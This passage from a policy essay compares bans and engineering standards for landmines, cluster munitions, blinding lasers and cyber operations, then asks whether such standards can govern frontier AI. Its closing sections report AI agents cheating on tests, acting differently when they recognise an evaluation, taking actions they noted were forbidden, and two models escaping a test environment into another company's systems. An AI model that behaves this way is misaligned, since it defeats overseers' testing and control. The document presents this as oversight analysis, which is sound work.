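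The later rise in casualties is weak evidence against the ban, because much of it happened outside the ban's reach. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria 1,602, together half of the world total, and neither country has joined the treaty. Armed groups also cause many casualties. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties, more than any other type. People make these mines from whatever explosives they can get, so a treaty between governments can't stop their production as easily as it can stop production in factories.

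The treaty's supporters should worry more about casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, the weapon the treaty was meant to eliminate. These casualties tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011.

Campaigners also credit the treaty with restraining states that never joined. Their best example is the United States, which stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and has barely used them since the Gulf War. The UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the ban passed by 142 votes to none in 1997, with 18 abstentions, and by 173 to 1 in 2024, with 14 abstentions.

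Other outsiders behaved differently. India and Pakistan laid mines along their border on a huge scale in 2001 and 2002, when Amended Protocol II already bound both. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since at least 1999. Myanmar has still voted for the resolution since 2022, because the ambassador of the government the army overthrew kept the country's seat. Unlike the United States, Myanmar's army had few alternatives to mines and worried little about its reputation. The stigma seems to have been most effective with governments that had little need for mines.

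### Cluster munitions: tested duds and real ones

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives called submunitions. Submunitions that fail to explode become, in effect, landmines. The argument over cluster munitions was about the dud rate, the share of submunitions that fail, so the case is an unusually direct test of whether a numerical standard predicts what happens in war.

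Israel fired M85 submunitions into Lebanon in 2006. The M85 had a self-destruct mechanism, and its makers and several armies cited trials with dud rates of around 1%. Researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organization, examined strike sites and found a dud rate of about 10%. Trials usually use munitions in good condition on hard, open ground, whereas in war old stock lands in mud, orchards and rubble.

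The United States faced the same dispute in 2023, when it sent Ukraine artillery shells that carry submunitions. The Pentagon said their dud rate was no higher than 2.35%. Specialists who clear cluster munitions had often reported rates of 10% to 30% for weapons of this kind. Some of these shells hold 72 submunitions, so 1,000 of them would leave:

| Dud rate | Unexploded submunitions |
|---|---|
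| 1% (the Pentagon's own target from 2008) | 720 |
| 2.35% (its figure for the shells sent to Ukraine) | about 1,700 |
| 10% (low end of clearance reports) | 7,200 |
| 30% (high end) | 21,600 |

In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that met the 1% target. In late 2017, with a year to go and no adequate replacements, it dropped the deadline so that commanders could keep the older weapons, an example of how governments that fear a war abandon standards as well as bans.

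States negotiated an international ban on cluster munitions before they tried to agree on a standard. Norway led talks outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, and more than 100 states have joined. The United States, Russia and China, which have not joined, and other countries with large stockpiles supported a CCW protocol in 2011 that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and exempted newer ones with certain safeguards.

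The draft text, published by the United Nations, put those exemptions in a technical annex. It asked only that any such weapons a state kept "should" leave as few duds as possible. It also specified that it would not affect the duties of states that had joined the 2008 convention. About 50 states, supported by the ICRC and campaigners, still rejected it because they feared that a weaker second treaty would make the weapons respectable again.

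Whether they were right depends on what the states that owned these weapons would have done. The United States said the draft would immediately have prohibited more than two million of its munitions. Without the draft, states outside the convention could still use all their cluster munitions, bound only by the general law of war, and Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, as Ukraine has against Russia. But the draft would have left modern designs legal, and the M85, which failed badly in Lebanon, had the kind of safeguard the draft accepted.

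The 2008 convention relies on engineering criteria too. It does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if the weapon meets all of these conditions:

- it has fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

Inspectors could check most of this list by taking a weapon apart, and none of it depends on a claimed dud rate. The German SMArt 155 shell meets the criteria. It releases two submunitions that descend slowly, scan the ground with heat sensors and radar, and fire at an armored vehicle if they find one. The negotiators of a humanitarian ban therefore accepted a weapon partly because it selects its own target. They judged that two charges aimed at vehicles would endanger fewer civilians than 72 scattered over a field.

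### Blinding lasers

By 1995 several countries had worked on portable lasers that could damage eyes at long range, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October, before any army had used such weapons widely, the CCW's parties banned them in Protocol IV. The United States cancelled its own similar laser program the same month.

No army is known to have used a blinding laser weapon in battle since the ban, the best record of any ban discussed here. Armies also gave up little by accepting it. They kept lasers for aiming, measuring distance and temporarily dazzling people, and they did not need to blind enemy soldiers they could shoot.

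The protocol on blinding lasers supports the ICRC's argument that early bans work best. But governments gave up these weapons when few of their generals wanted them, whereas several armies already want drones that can hunt people.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty. They cited the growing threat from Russia and Belarus and wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their forces. Finland followed in April. A state must give six months' notice, so the three Baltic exits took effect on December 27, 2025, Finland's on January 10, 2026, and Poland's on February 20. No state had left the treaty before. In March 2025, Lithuania also became the first state to leave the cluster munition convention.

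Their armies had recently seen less need for mines. In January 2024 Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines do little against mechanized troops, that watching minefields day and night takes many soldiers, and that his forces had more effective weapons. The commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that an expert assessment had found no current need to withdraw. In 2022 Finland's military did not consider mines a critical capability.

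The ICRC also cites Iraq, which laid nearly nine million mines before the 1991 war, expecting them to delay its enemies for days. Coalition forces got through in hours. Defenders of the withdrawals can point to Ukraine, where dense Russian minefields badly slowed the 2023 counteroffensive. Mines work far better when artillery and drones cover them, as they did there. The generals may have been slow to learn from that, or the politicians may have wanted above all to show resolve. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat.

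New production of anti-personnel mines is now likely. Poland and Finland plan to make millions of them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026), written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, criticizes the Finnish plan. Finland destroyed about one million mines after joining the Mine Ban Treaty.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal during a war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argues that Russia's invasion fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had joined, since Russia had promised in 1994 not to attack it. ICBL-CMC replies that the treaty has no provision for suspension and was written to apply in war. This legal reply is strong, but it is understandable that a government under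 invasion found it unpersuasive when Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine.

Ukraine had already broken the Mine Ban Treaty by missing its 2010 deadline to destroy its stocks. Human Rights Watch also reported that Ukrainian rockets scattered mines around Izium in 2022, while Russia held the city, and that the mines caused at least 11 civilian casualties. Each rocket was built to carry 312 PFM-1S mines, which are supposed to destroy themselves within about 40 hours. If 10% failed to do so, as the 1996 standard allows, each rocket would leave about 31 mines on the ground. Ukraine opened an investigation but has not announced the result.

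American policy on mines has swung back and forth, with four administrations in a row changing the rules without needing another government's agreement. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to use or export anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. In November and December 2024 it announced two transfers to Ukraine, stressing that the mines would switch themselves off. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Hegseth had reversed the 2022 policy and ordered a new one within 90 days.

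### Did the ban fail?

Critics of bans can argue that a ban restrains states very little if they keep it only until they need the weapon. European members stayed in the mine ban treaty while they felt safe, and those nearest to Russia left when they no longer did. Many governments had also joined because they had no use for mines, so the treaty restrained them even less.

Supporters point out that five of the treaty's 166 parties left while Lebanon joined, leaving 162. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. The five gave notice and left legally rather than violating the treaty, which had been in force for more than 26 years. In that time, most of the world's armies learned to plan without anti-personnel mines.

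The ban's supporters have the stronger argument, mainly because standards did no better under the same pressure. Russia is a party to Amended Protocol II, and in 2024 Ukraine and 45 other delegations accused it of failing to comply with the convention and its protocols, including by dropping PFM-1 mines from drones into populated areas. If a threatened state's withdrawal counts as a failure of the ban, an aggressor's violations also count as a failure of the standard. The states that withdrew at least had few mines in stock because of the ban.

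Standards and bans have also worked together. All five states that left the Ottawa treaty are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so any mines they scatter from the air must self-destruct, and any mines that don't self-destruct must be kept behind fences. Governments that fear a ban will collapse in a crisis therefore have a reason to keep a standard as well, and the objectors of 2011 may have been too quick to assume that a standard would only undermine a ban.

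The withdrawal clause is relevant to drafting rules for autonomous weapons. Forbidding withdrawal during war stops a government from dropping its promises just as they begin to matter. But in Ukraine's case it led to an unlawful suspension, which may damage the treaty more than withdrawal would have. Allowing wartime withdrawal, with long notice and a duty to record where the weapons are, might have preserved more of the rules.

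A ban on autonomous weapons would lack one advantage of the mine ban, which is that rearming is slow. To restore its old arsenal, Finland has to design, order and pay for a million new mines, and voters and allies can object at each stage. A state that left a ban on drones that hunt people might need only a software update to rearm.

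## Cyber operations: agreed norms without a ban

The software is the whole weapon in a cyberattack, so a state can rearm even faster than it could with drones. No treaty bans cyber weapons or limits how many a state may hold. Governments agreed in 2015 on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior, and some now also regulate the security of the products that hackers break into. Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons but wants one on cyber operations.

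### Why no treaty bans cyber weapons

Suppose hackers working for an intelligence service break into the computers that run a power company's switches. They can copy the network plans, which is spying, and international law does not generally forbid spying. They could also use the same access to open the switches and black out a city. Until they do, an outsider can hardly tell which operation is under way. The company's own security testers use much the same software, because they also look for weaknesses by breaking in.

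A treaty would therefore have to ban a purpose rather than a tool, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But inspectors could not compare quantities of hacking tools as they do with chemicals, and most major powers want to keep spying.

Governments also disagree about what a treaty should cover. Russia prefers the term "international information security", which can cover what people publish as well as the safety of networks. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against extremism* (2026) recounts how Russia started the talks that led to a UN convention on cybercrime, which in the end covered hacking and fraud. The convention is binding, but it requires states to prosecute criminals and does not regulate their own military hackers.

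The UN Charter forbids the use of force, but few cyber operations are destructive enough to count as force. In July 2025 a UN working group considered saying that an operation may be a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, the sentence was removed at the request of Russia, Cuba, Iran and others.

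### The eleven norms

Experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, set out the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). That December, the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to be guided by the report, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

| Subject | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law; not attack other states' computer emergency teams or misuse their own; not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber acts |
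| Security | Protect their own critical infrastructure; keep supply chains trustworthy and try to stop malicious tools from spreading; encourage people to report software flaws responsibly |
| Cooperation | Work together against harmful practices; exchange information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists; respond when a state under attack asks for help |
| Judgment and rights | Weigh all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to attribute; respect human rights online |

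The norm on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, covers only a state's activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and the experts added that the norms do not limit anything the law allows. How much the norm forbids therefore depends on international law, and states disagree about how to interpret it. France holds that a hostile intrusion into its networks can violate its sovereignty. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that an intrusion can violate, so it would call fewer intrusions unlawful.

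Lawyers have tried to settle such questions in the Tallinn Manual, a project organized by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. The 2017 edition contains 154 rules, according to Defense Daily, and covers everyday incidents as well as war. It defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects, and most of the experts thought data was not an object. On that view, a program that only erases a city's tax records in wartime might not be an "attack", and the rules that protect civilian objects from attack would not apply. Governments can ignore the manual because it represents only its authors' views, according to the CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page.

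### From working groups to a permanent forum

The next group of UN experts failed to agree in 2017, partly because of disputes over self-defense and the law of war. The General Assembly then set up two rival groups, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Both reached agreement in 2021, and a second open working group, which every state could join, met until July 2025.

That group's final report created a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. Its two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from December 7 to 11. The Mechanism inherited the eleven norms, the dispute over binding rules and a consensus rule like the CCW's, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. States kept out 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied, since any one government could block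 an applicant without giving a reason.

The need for consensus also shaped the 2025 report. The United States wanted it to address malware that states plant in each other's infrastructure for later use, but delegates could not agree and left the subject out. They endorsed building security into products from the start but included no concrete measures. A voluntary checklist for putting the norms into practice had broad support, but Russia and Iran opposed adopting it, so delegates agreed only to keep discussing it.

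### Russia and Western states on two treaties

In March 2024 Russia told the working group that it was "just untenable" to claim that existing rules suffice for cyberspace, and that only a universal binding treaty could prevent conflict there (Russian Federation, *Statement by the Russian Delegation at the Seventh Session*, 2024). Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria had already circulated a draft concept for such a treaty (United Nations, *Letter dated 15 May 2023*, 2023). Russia pressed for binding agreements again at the July 2026 session, according to the Russian association NAIIS (*Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*, 2026).

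On autonomous weapons, by contrast, Russia holds that existing law is enough, and it opposed any legally binding instrument on them (Russian Federation, 2021).

| | Autonomous weapons | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The law of war applies fully; no new treaty | Disputes that the law of war applies; wants a treaty |
| United States | The law of war applies; no binding treaty now | The law of war applies; carry out the norms, no new binding duties |
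| Ireland | The law of war applies; negotiate a binding treaty | The law of war applies; carry out the norms first |

Russia argues that cyberspace needs new law because it has special features: operations cross borders, attackers are hard to identify, products can hide harmful functions, and the technology has civilian uses. But a drone's targeting software can also hide functions and has civilian uses. Russia's 2024 paper on autonomous weapons does not explain why similar features call for new law in cyberspace but not for these weapons. It proposes tests, limits on targets and a means of deactivation, and lets each state choose among them.

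Russia's own advantage explains its push for a treaty better than a belief that voluntary norms are too weak. A government with that belief would have had good reason to accept the checklist as a start. Ukraine told the working group that states unready for a voluntary self-check were hardly ready for a binding document. Russia said its treaty would "settle the issue of political attribution", meaning public accusations by other governments, and Russia is among the states accused most often. The treaty could also postpone accountability. According to a critique from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Russia and Iran argued in March 2023 that states would be accountable for their conduct in cyberspace only once a binding treaty existed.

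The United States consistently resists new binding rules on both AI and cyber operations. In 2025 it refused to accept a working group on international law because some states would use it "to advance new, legally binding obligations", according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). But it is also among the strongest powers in both fields, so its consistency could reflect self-interest as well as principle.

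Western governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have also taken the opposite position on cyber operations. Ireland asked for a weapons treaty in November, but on cyber operations it backed the European Union, which gave carrying out existing norms priority over writing new ones. Ireland has a respectable reason for the difference. Every state in the Geneva talks accepts that the law of war covers autonomous weapons, so a treaty on them could only add to that law. But Russia, China, Cuba and others dispute that it covers cyber operations, so a cyber treaty might provide less protection than most governments believe they already have. Ireland's position would be easier to trust if the government said whether it would support a cyber treaty that began by affirming that the law of war applies.

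Brazil and Mexico come closest to consistently preferring law. Both asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and a dedicated legal group in the cyber talks, though neither endorsed Russia's draft by doing so. The evidence suggests that Russia takes whichever position gives it an advantage, so its claim in Geneva that existing law is enough deserves little weight as a statement of principle. The claim could still be correct, and governments with more consistent records also make it.

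### Export controls on hacking tools

Some governments tried to control the tools instead of their use. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, that agree on lists of goods whose export needs a license. It is not a treaty, and each member writes its own law. In December 2013, after researchers had found European spyware on the devices of dissidents abroad, the members added rules on "intrusion software".

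The rules defined intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections in order to extract or change data or take over how a program runs. They required a license for the systems that create, deliver and control it and for the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not for the software itself, because victims carry it across borders on infected phones.

Security researchers objected most strongly to the controls on exporting knowledge. Under the draft rule that the US Commerce Department published in May 2015, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's browser might have needed a license to send the company a working demonstration, because she would be exporting knowledge of how to break into a computer. The flaw would have stayed open while she waited. Google said it would need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. Hewlett-Packard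 withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year over the legal complications.

The Commerce Department received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical, and dropped the draft. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted information that people share to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack, and narrowed the rule on software to tools that command and control intrusions. The United States applied the revised rules in 2022, with a further exception for most ordinary security work.

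The researchers were right about the wording, although EU countries had applied the original version since the end of 2014 without halting security research. The rules also had some effect on the companies they targeted. Italy withdrew the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export license in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a license.

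But a licensing system depends on the government that issues the licenses. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, and its defense ministry approved exports of Pegasus, the spyware that NSO Group sold to governments that used it against journalists. Wassenaar's controls also leave out software that anyone can freely download. In 2025 the UN working group called for "meaningful action" on the spyware market but dropped proposals for oversight.

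### Security rules for products

Rules on products instead work by making them harder to break into, whoever the attacker is. In April 2023 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries published guidance on making products "secure by design". It advised manufacturers, for example, to stop shipping devices with a shared default password. The following year more than 60 software companies signed a voluntary pledge with seven such goals. Neither the guidance nor the pledge carries a penalty.

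The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems, and its duties arrive in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | All the main duties on design, updates and documentation apply |

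From 2027, manufacturers may not sell a product with a known exploitable flaw. They must ship products with secure settings, limit access to authorized users and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but some products more important to security need an outside assessor, as Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

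The reporting duty is already in force. A router maker that learns criminals are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Once a fix is available, it has 14 days to send a final report. The duty continues after the company stops supporting the router, but it need not search its old products for flaws, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

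Dozens of security specialists warned in 2023 that the reporting duty would give government agencies a collection of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the agencies' own governments could use. Lawmakers limited the duty to flaws that attackers are already exploiting and allowed the agencies to delay passing on a report in exceptional cases. These limits reduce the danger but still require trust in the agencies.

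The act exempts products developed exclusively for defense or national security. Its binding security standards therefore apply to a doorbell camera but not to a military drone, even though an enemy is far more likely to attack the drone.

### What states did after 2015

The norms had a bad start. In the month the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments and Ukraine blame Russian military intelligence for that operation and several later ones, which Russia denies:

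| Operation | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | Blackout for several hours | US criminal charges in 2020 |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destroyed data in companies worldwide | Public blame in February 2018; US sanctions in March 2018; EU sanctions in 2020 |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | Disrupted the opening ceremony's systems | US criminal charges in 2020 |
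| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Cut communications as Russia invaded Ukraine | Public blame in May 2022 |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Cut off Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with some 24 million customers | Ukraine blamed the same hackers |

NotPetya did the most damage. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to hospitals, banks and foreign companies. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the data. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. A former White House official put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The operation breached at least two of the norms, those on critical infrastructure and supply chain integrity.

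NotPetya spread partly through an attack method that the US National Security Agency had developed and an unknown group had stolen and published. The agency reportedly used the underlying flaw for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it, which is hard to reconcile with the norm on reporting flaws. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American hackers had planted code in Russia's power grid.

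The operations continued despite attributions and sanctions, though the officers whom the United States charged can hardly travel to the West. A narrower promise provides better evidence of restraint. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, China agreed not to hack companies to steal their secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply by 2016, though the decline had begun a year before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

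NotPetya struck civilians indiscriminately during an armed conflict, so on the view most governments hold, it was probably already unlawful. A new treaty would have added little without a trusted body to establish who was responsible, though supporters of a treaty can argue that a voluntary norm was always likely to fail. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed such a body in 2017, along with a binding "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians. Microsoft, like the chemical manufacturers, could support a ban without losing a product.

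The war in Ukraine shows a similar limit on standards for weapons, since better controls can prevent mistakes but not deliberate attacks. Russian operators steer some drones through a fiber-optic cable that nobody can jam, so they can call off an attack until the last moment. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians deliberately. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025.

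### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that lets AI agents search for a way into a network and learn from each failure. Testers originally built such programs to check their own defenses, so they raise the problem that defeated the first Wassenaar rules. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the best-known of these programs.

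The agency found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. That finding supports security standards, and so does NotPetya, because Microsoft had published a fix for the stolen method three months before the attack. The British government reports that organizations with the basic controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims, though some of that gap probably exists because careful organizations are more likely to join.

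AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But the agency's technology chief expects attackers to gain more in the short term.

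Hardening systems may not be enough if AI makes attacks cheaper, as some invented figures show. A criminal profits on average if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. Suppose a successful break-in earns £50,000 and each attempt costs £500. If standards cut the chance of success from 2% to 0.5%, the average return falls from £1,000 to £250, and the criminal loses money. If AI then cuts the cost of an attempt to £20, the same target is profitable again, and defenders would have to push the chance of success below 0.04% to make attacks unprofitable. A government that attacks for political reasons may not care about the cost.

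None of this can yet be credited to the Cyber Resilience Act, because its design rules do not apply until December 2027. Even then, they will mostly cover new products. They will not cover a router bought in 2025 unless its maker substantially changes it, and that router may still be connected in 2032.

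## Whether engineering standards can govern frontier general-purpose AI

The EU can set security rules for routers because it knows what they are used for. Frontier general-purpose AI models, the most capable AI models, have no fixed purpose. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can draft a letter, look for flaws in a bank's software and summarize intercepted phone calls, and Anthropic doesn't know in advance which of these a customer will want.

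Engineers can specify what a tank-hunting drone should attack, over what area and for how long, and then test it over similar terrain. Nobody can write such a specification for a model that takes any instruction in plain language. Testers can only try it on some tasks and hope that the results carry over to the rest.

### How a general model reaches an army

An army can get a model by contract, either from the developer or from a company that builds the model into its own product. It can also download one, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with enough computers can then run and modify a copy.

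In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's Llama model to build a tool for processing military intelligence. Meta's license forbade military use, and the company said the use was unauthorized, but it had no practical way to withdraw the model. Within days Meta made Llama available to American defense agencies.

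To govern a system, an engineering standard needs a stated requirement, a test that predicts behavior in use, an independent checker, and a consequence for failing:

| What a standard needs | The tank-hunting drone | A frontier general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated requirement | Attack only listed vehicles, in a set area, for a set time | A few named dangers to look for, or procedures the developer must follow |
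| Predictive test | Trial flights over similar ground | Sample tasks, which the model may recognize as a test |
| Independent checker | The Pentagon's testing office | The EU's AI Office, government institutes, evaluators the developer lets in |
| Consequence | The ministry refuses to buy it | Fines and sales restrictions in the EU, smaller fines in California |

### What the existing rules require

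Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, share information with companies that build products on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

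These duties lack detail, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work fits the code.

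The code requires developers to always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer, rather than the code, sets the acceptable level of risk and explains its choice.

Part of the code concerns the company rather than the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment that requires developers to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This helps with the problem of many small decisions that nobody answers for, because a regulator can at least learn who was supposed to notice a danger. But even if able people fill all four jobs, they can misjudge a model and the company can still release it.

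The AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Suppose a European army buys targeting software that a contractor built on a model anyone can rent. The model's developer still has to test the model and report serious incidents, because it also sells the model to civilians, but the act leaves the targeting software to the army. Targeting is not one of the code's four dangers, so the code gives the developer little reason to check whether its model mistakes tractors for tanks.

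California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on the risks of each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of dangers. It sets no minimum safety level for models, but a company that breaks its own published framework is liable. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it barely applies to the Pentagon's use of a model.

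New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Congress could still override such state laws. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, would have replaced so much state law that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Several companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. A company typically names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it.

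A company can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. There may be good technical reasons for such changes. OpenAI's April 2025 framework goes further, allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Governments that oppose a ban because others might cheat use the same reasoning.

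### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Testers can measure some kinds of misbehavior fairly well. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, cheat on their work. The results come from 25 scenarios, and these five models show the range:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
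|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so these figures are useful to buyers. Google makes both Gemini models, which suggests that inspecting a company's procedures can't replace testing each model.

Models have also cheated in government tests. According to The Decoder, every frontier model that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. One noted that an action might be prohibited and then took it anyway. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat. It counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a test or did something the rules explicitly forbade. The institute used another AI model to search the records for violations, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because that monitor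 may miss some.

Cheating on a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that solve a task using information they should not have had, such as details of the software bug they are meant to fix. A ministry that bought such a model because of its test score would find out in use that it could not do the work. NIST's reviewers confirmed by hand each case they reported, but said their tools may have missed others.

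### When a model recognizes the test

Unlike a drone's image classifier, which behaves the same whether or not officials are watching, a frontier model can pick up clues that it is in a test, such as an artificial file name or a scenario that is too neat. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The same model cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios.

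Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of the test runs and never cheats in those. If its cheating rate in real work is *c*, the testers will measure (1 − *r*) × *c*. The real rate is therefore the measured rate divided by (1 − *r*):

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Measured cheating rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 98% | 0.8% | 40% |

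Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves this way. Tests could also overstate how often a model breaks rules, because it might break them more readily in something that looks like a puzzle than in a customer's accounts. But testers who don't know *r* can't tell which row applies, and more trials of the same kind won't tell them. Three thousand runs without a violation would show a rate below 1 in 1,000 only for situations that the model treats like those runs.

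Regulators have dealt with software that recognizes tests before. In 2015, American officials revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. One response was to measure cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in use, which is possible when a developer runs the model on its own servers but much harder on a classified military network.

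Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report replaces a single pass mark with a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is unlikely. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

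METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk.

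Their agreement therefore gives little assurance about the next model. If the main reason to call a July model safe is its limited abilities, a more capable successor needs a new safety argument, just as a drone needs new trials after engineers retrain it.

### Who checks the developers

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office has had the legal power since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (Gao, 2026, *EU AI Oversight Enters the Stage of "Substantive Enforcement"*). But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is fewer than the 46 whom Hegseth left in the Pentagon's testing office.

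The office also depends on what companies tell it. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped pass the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

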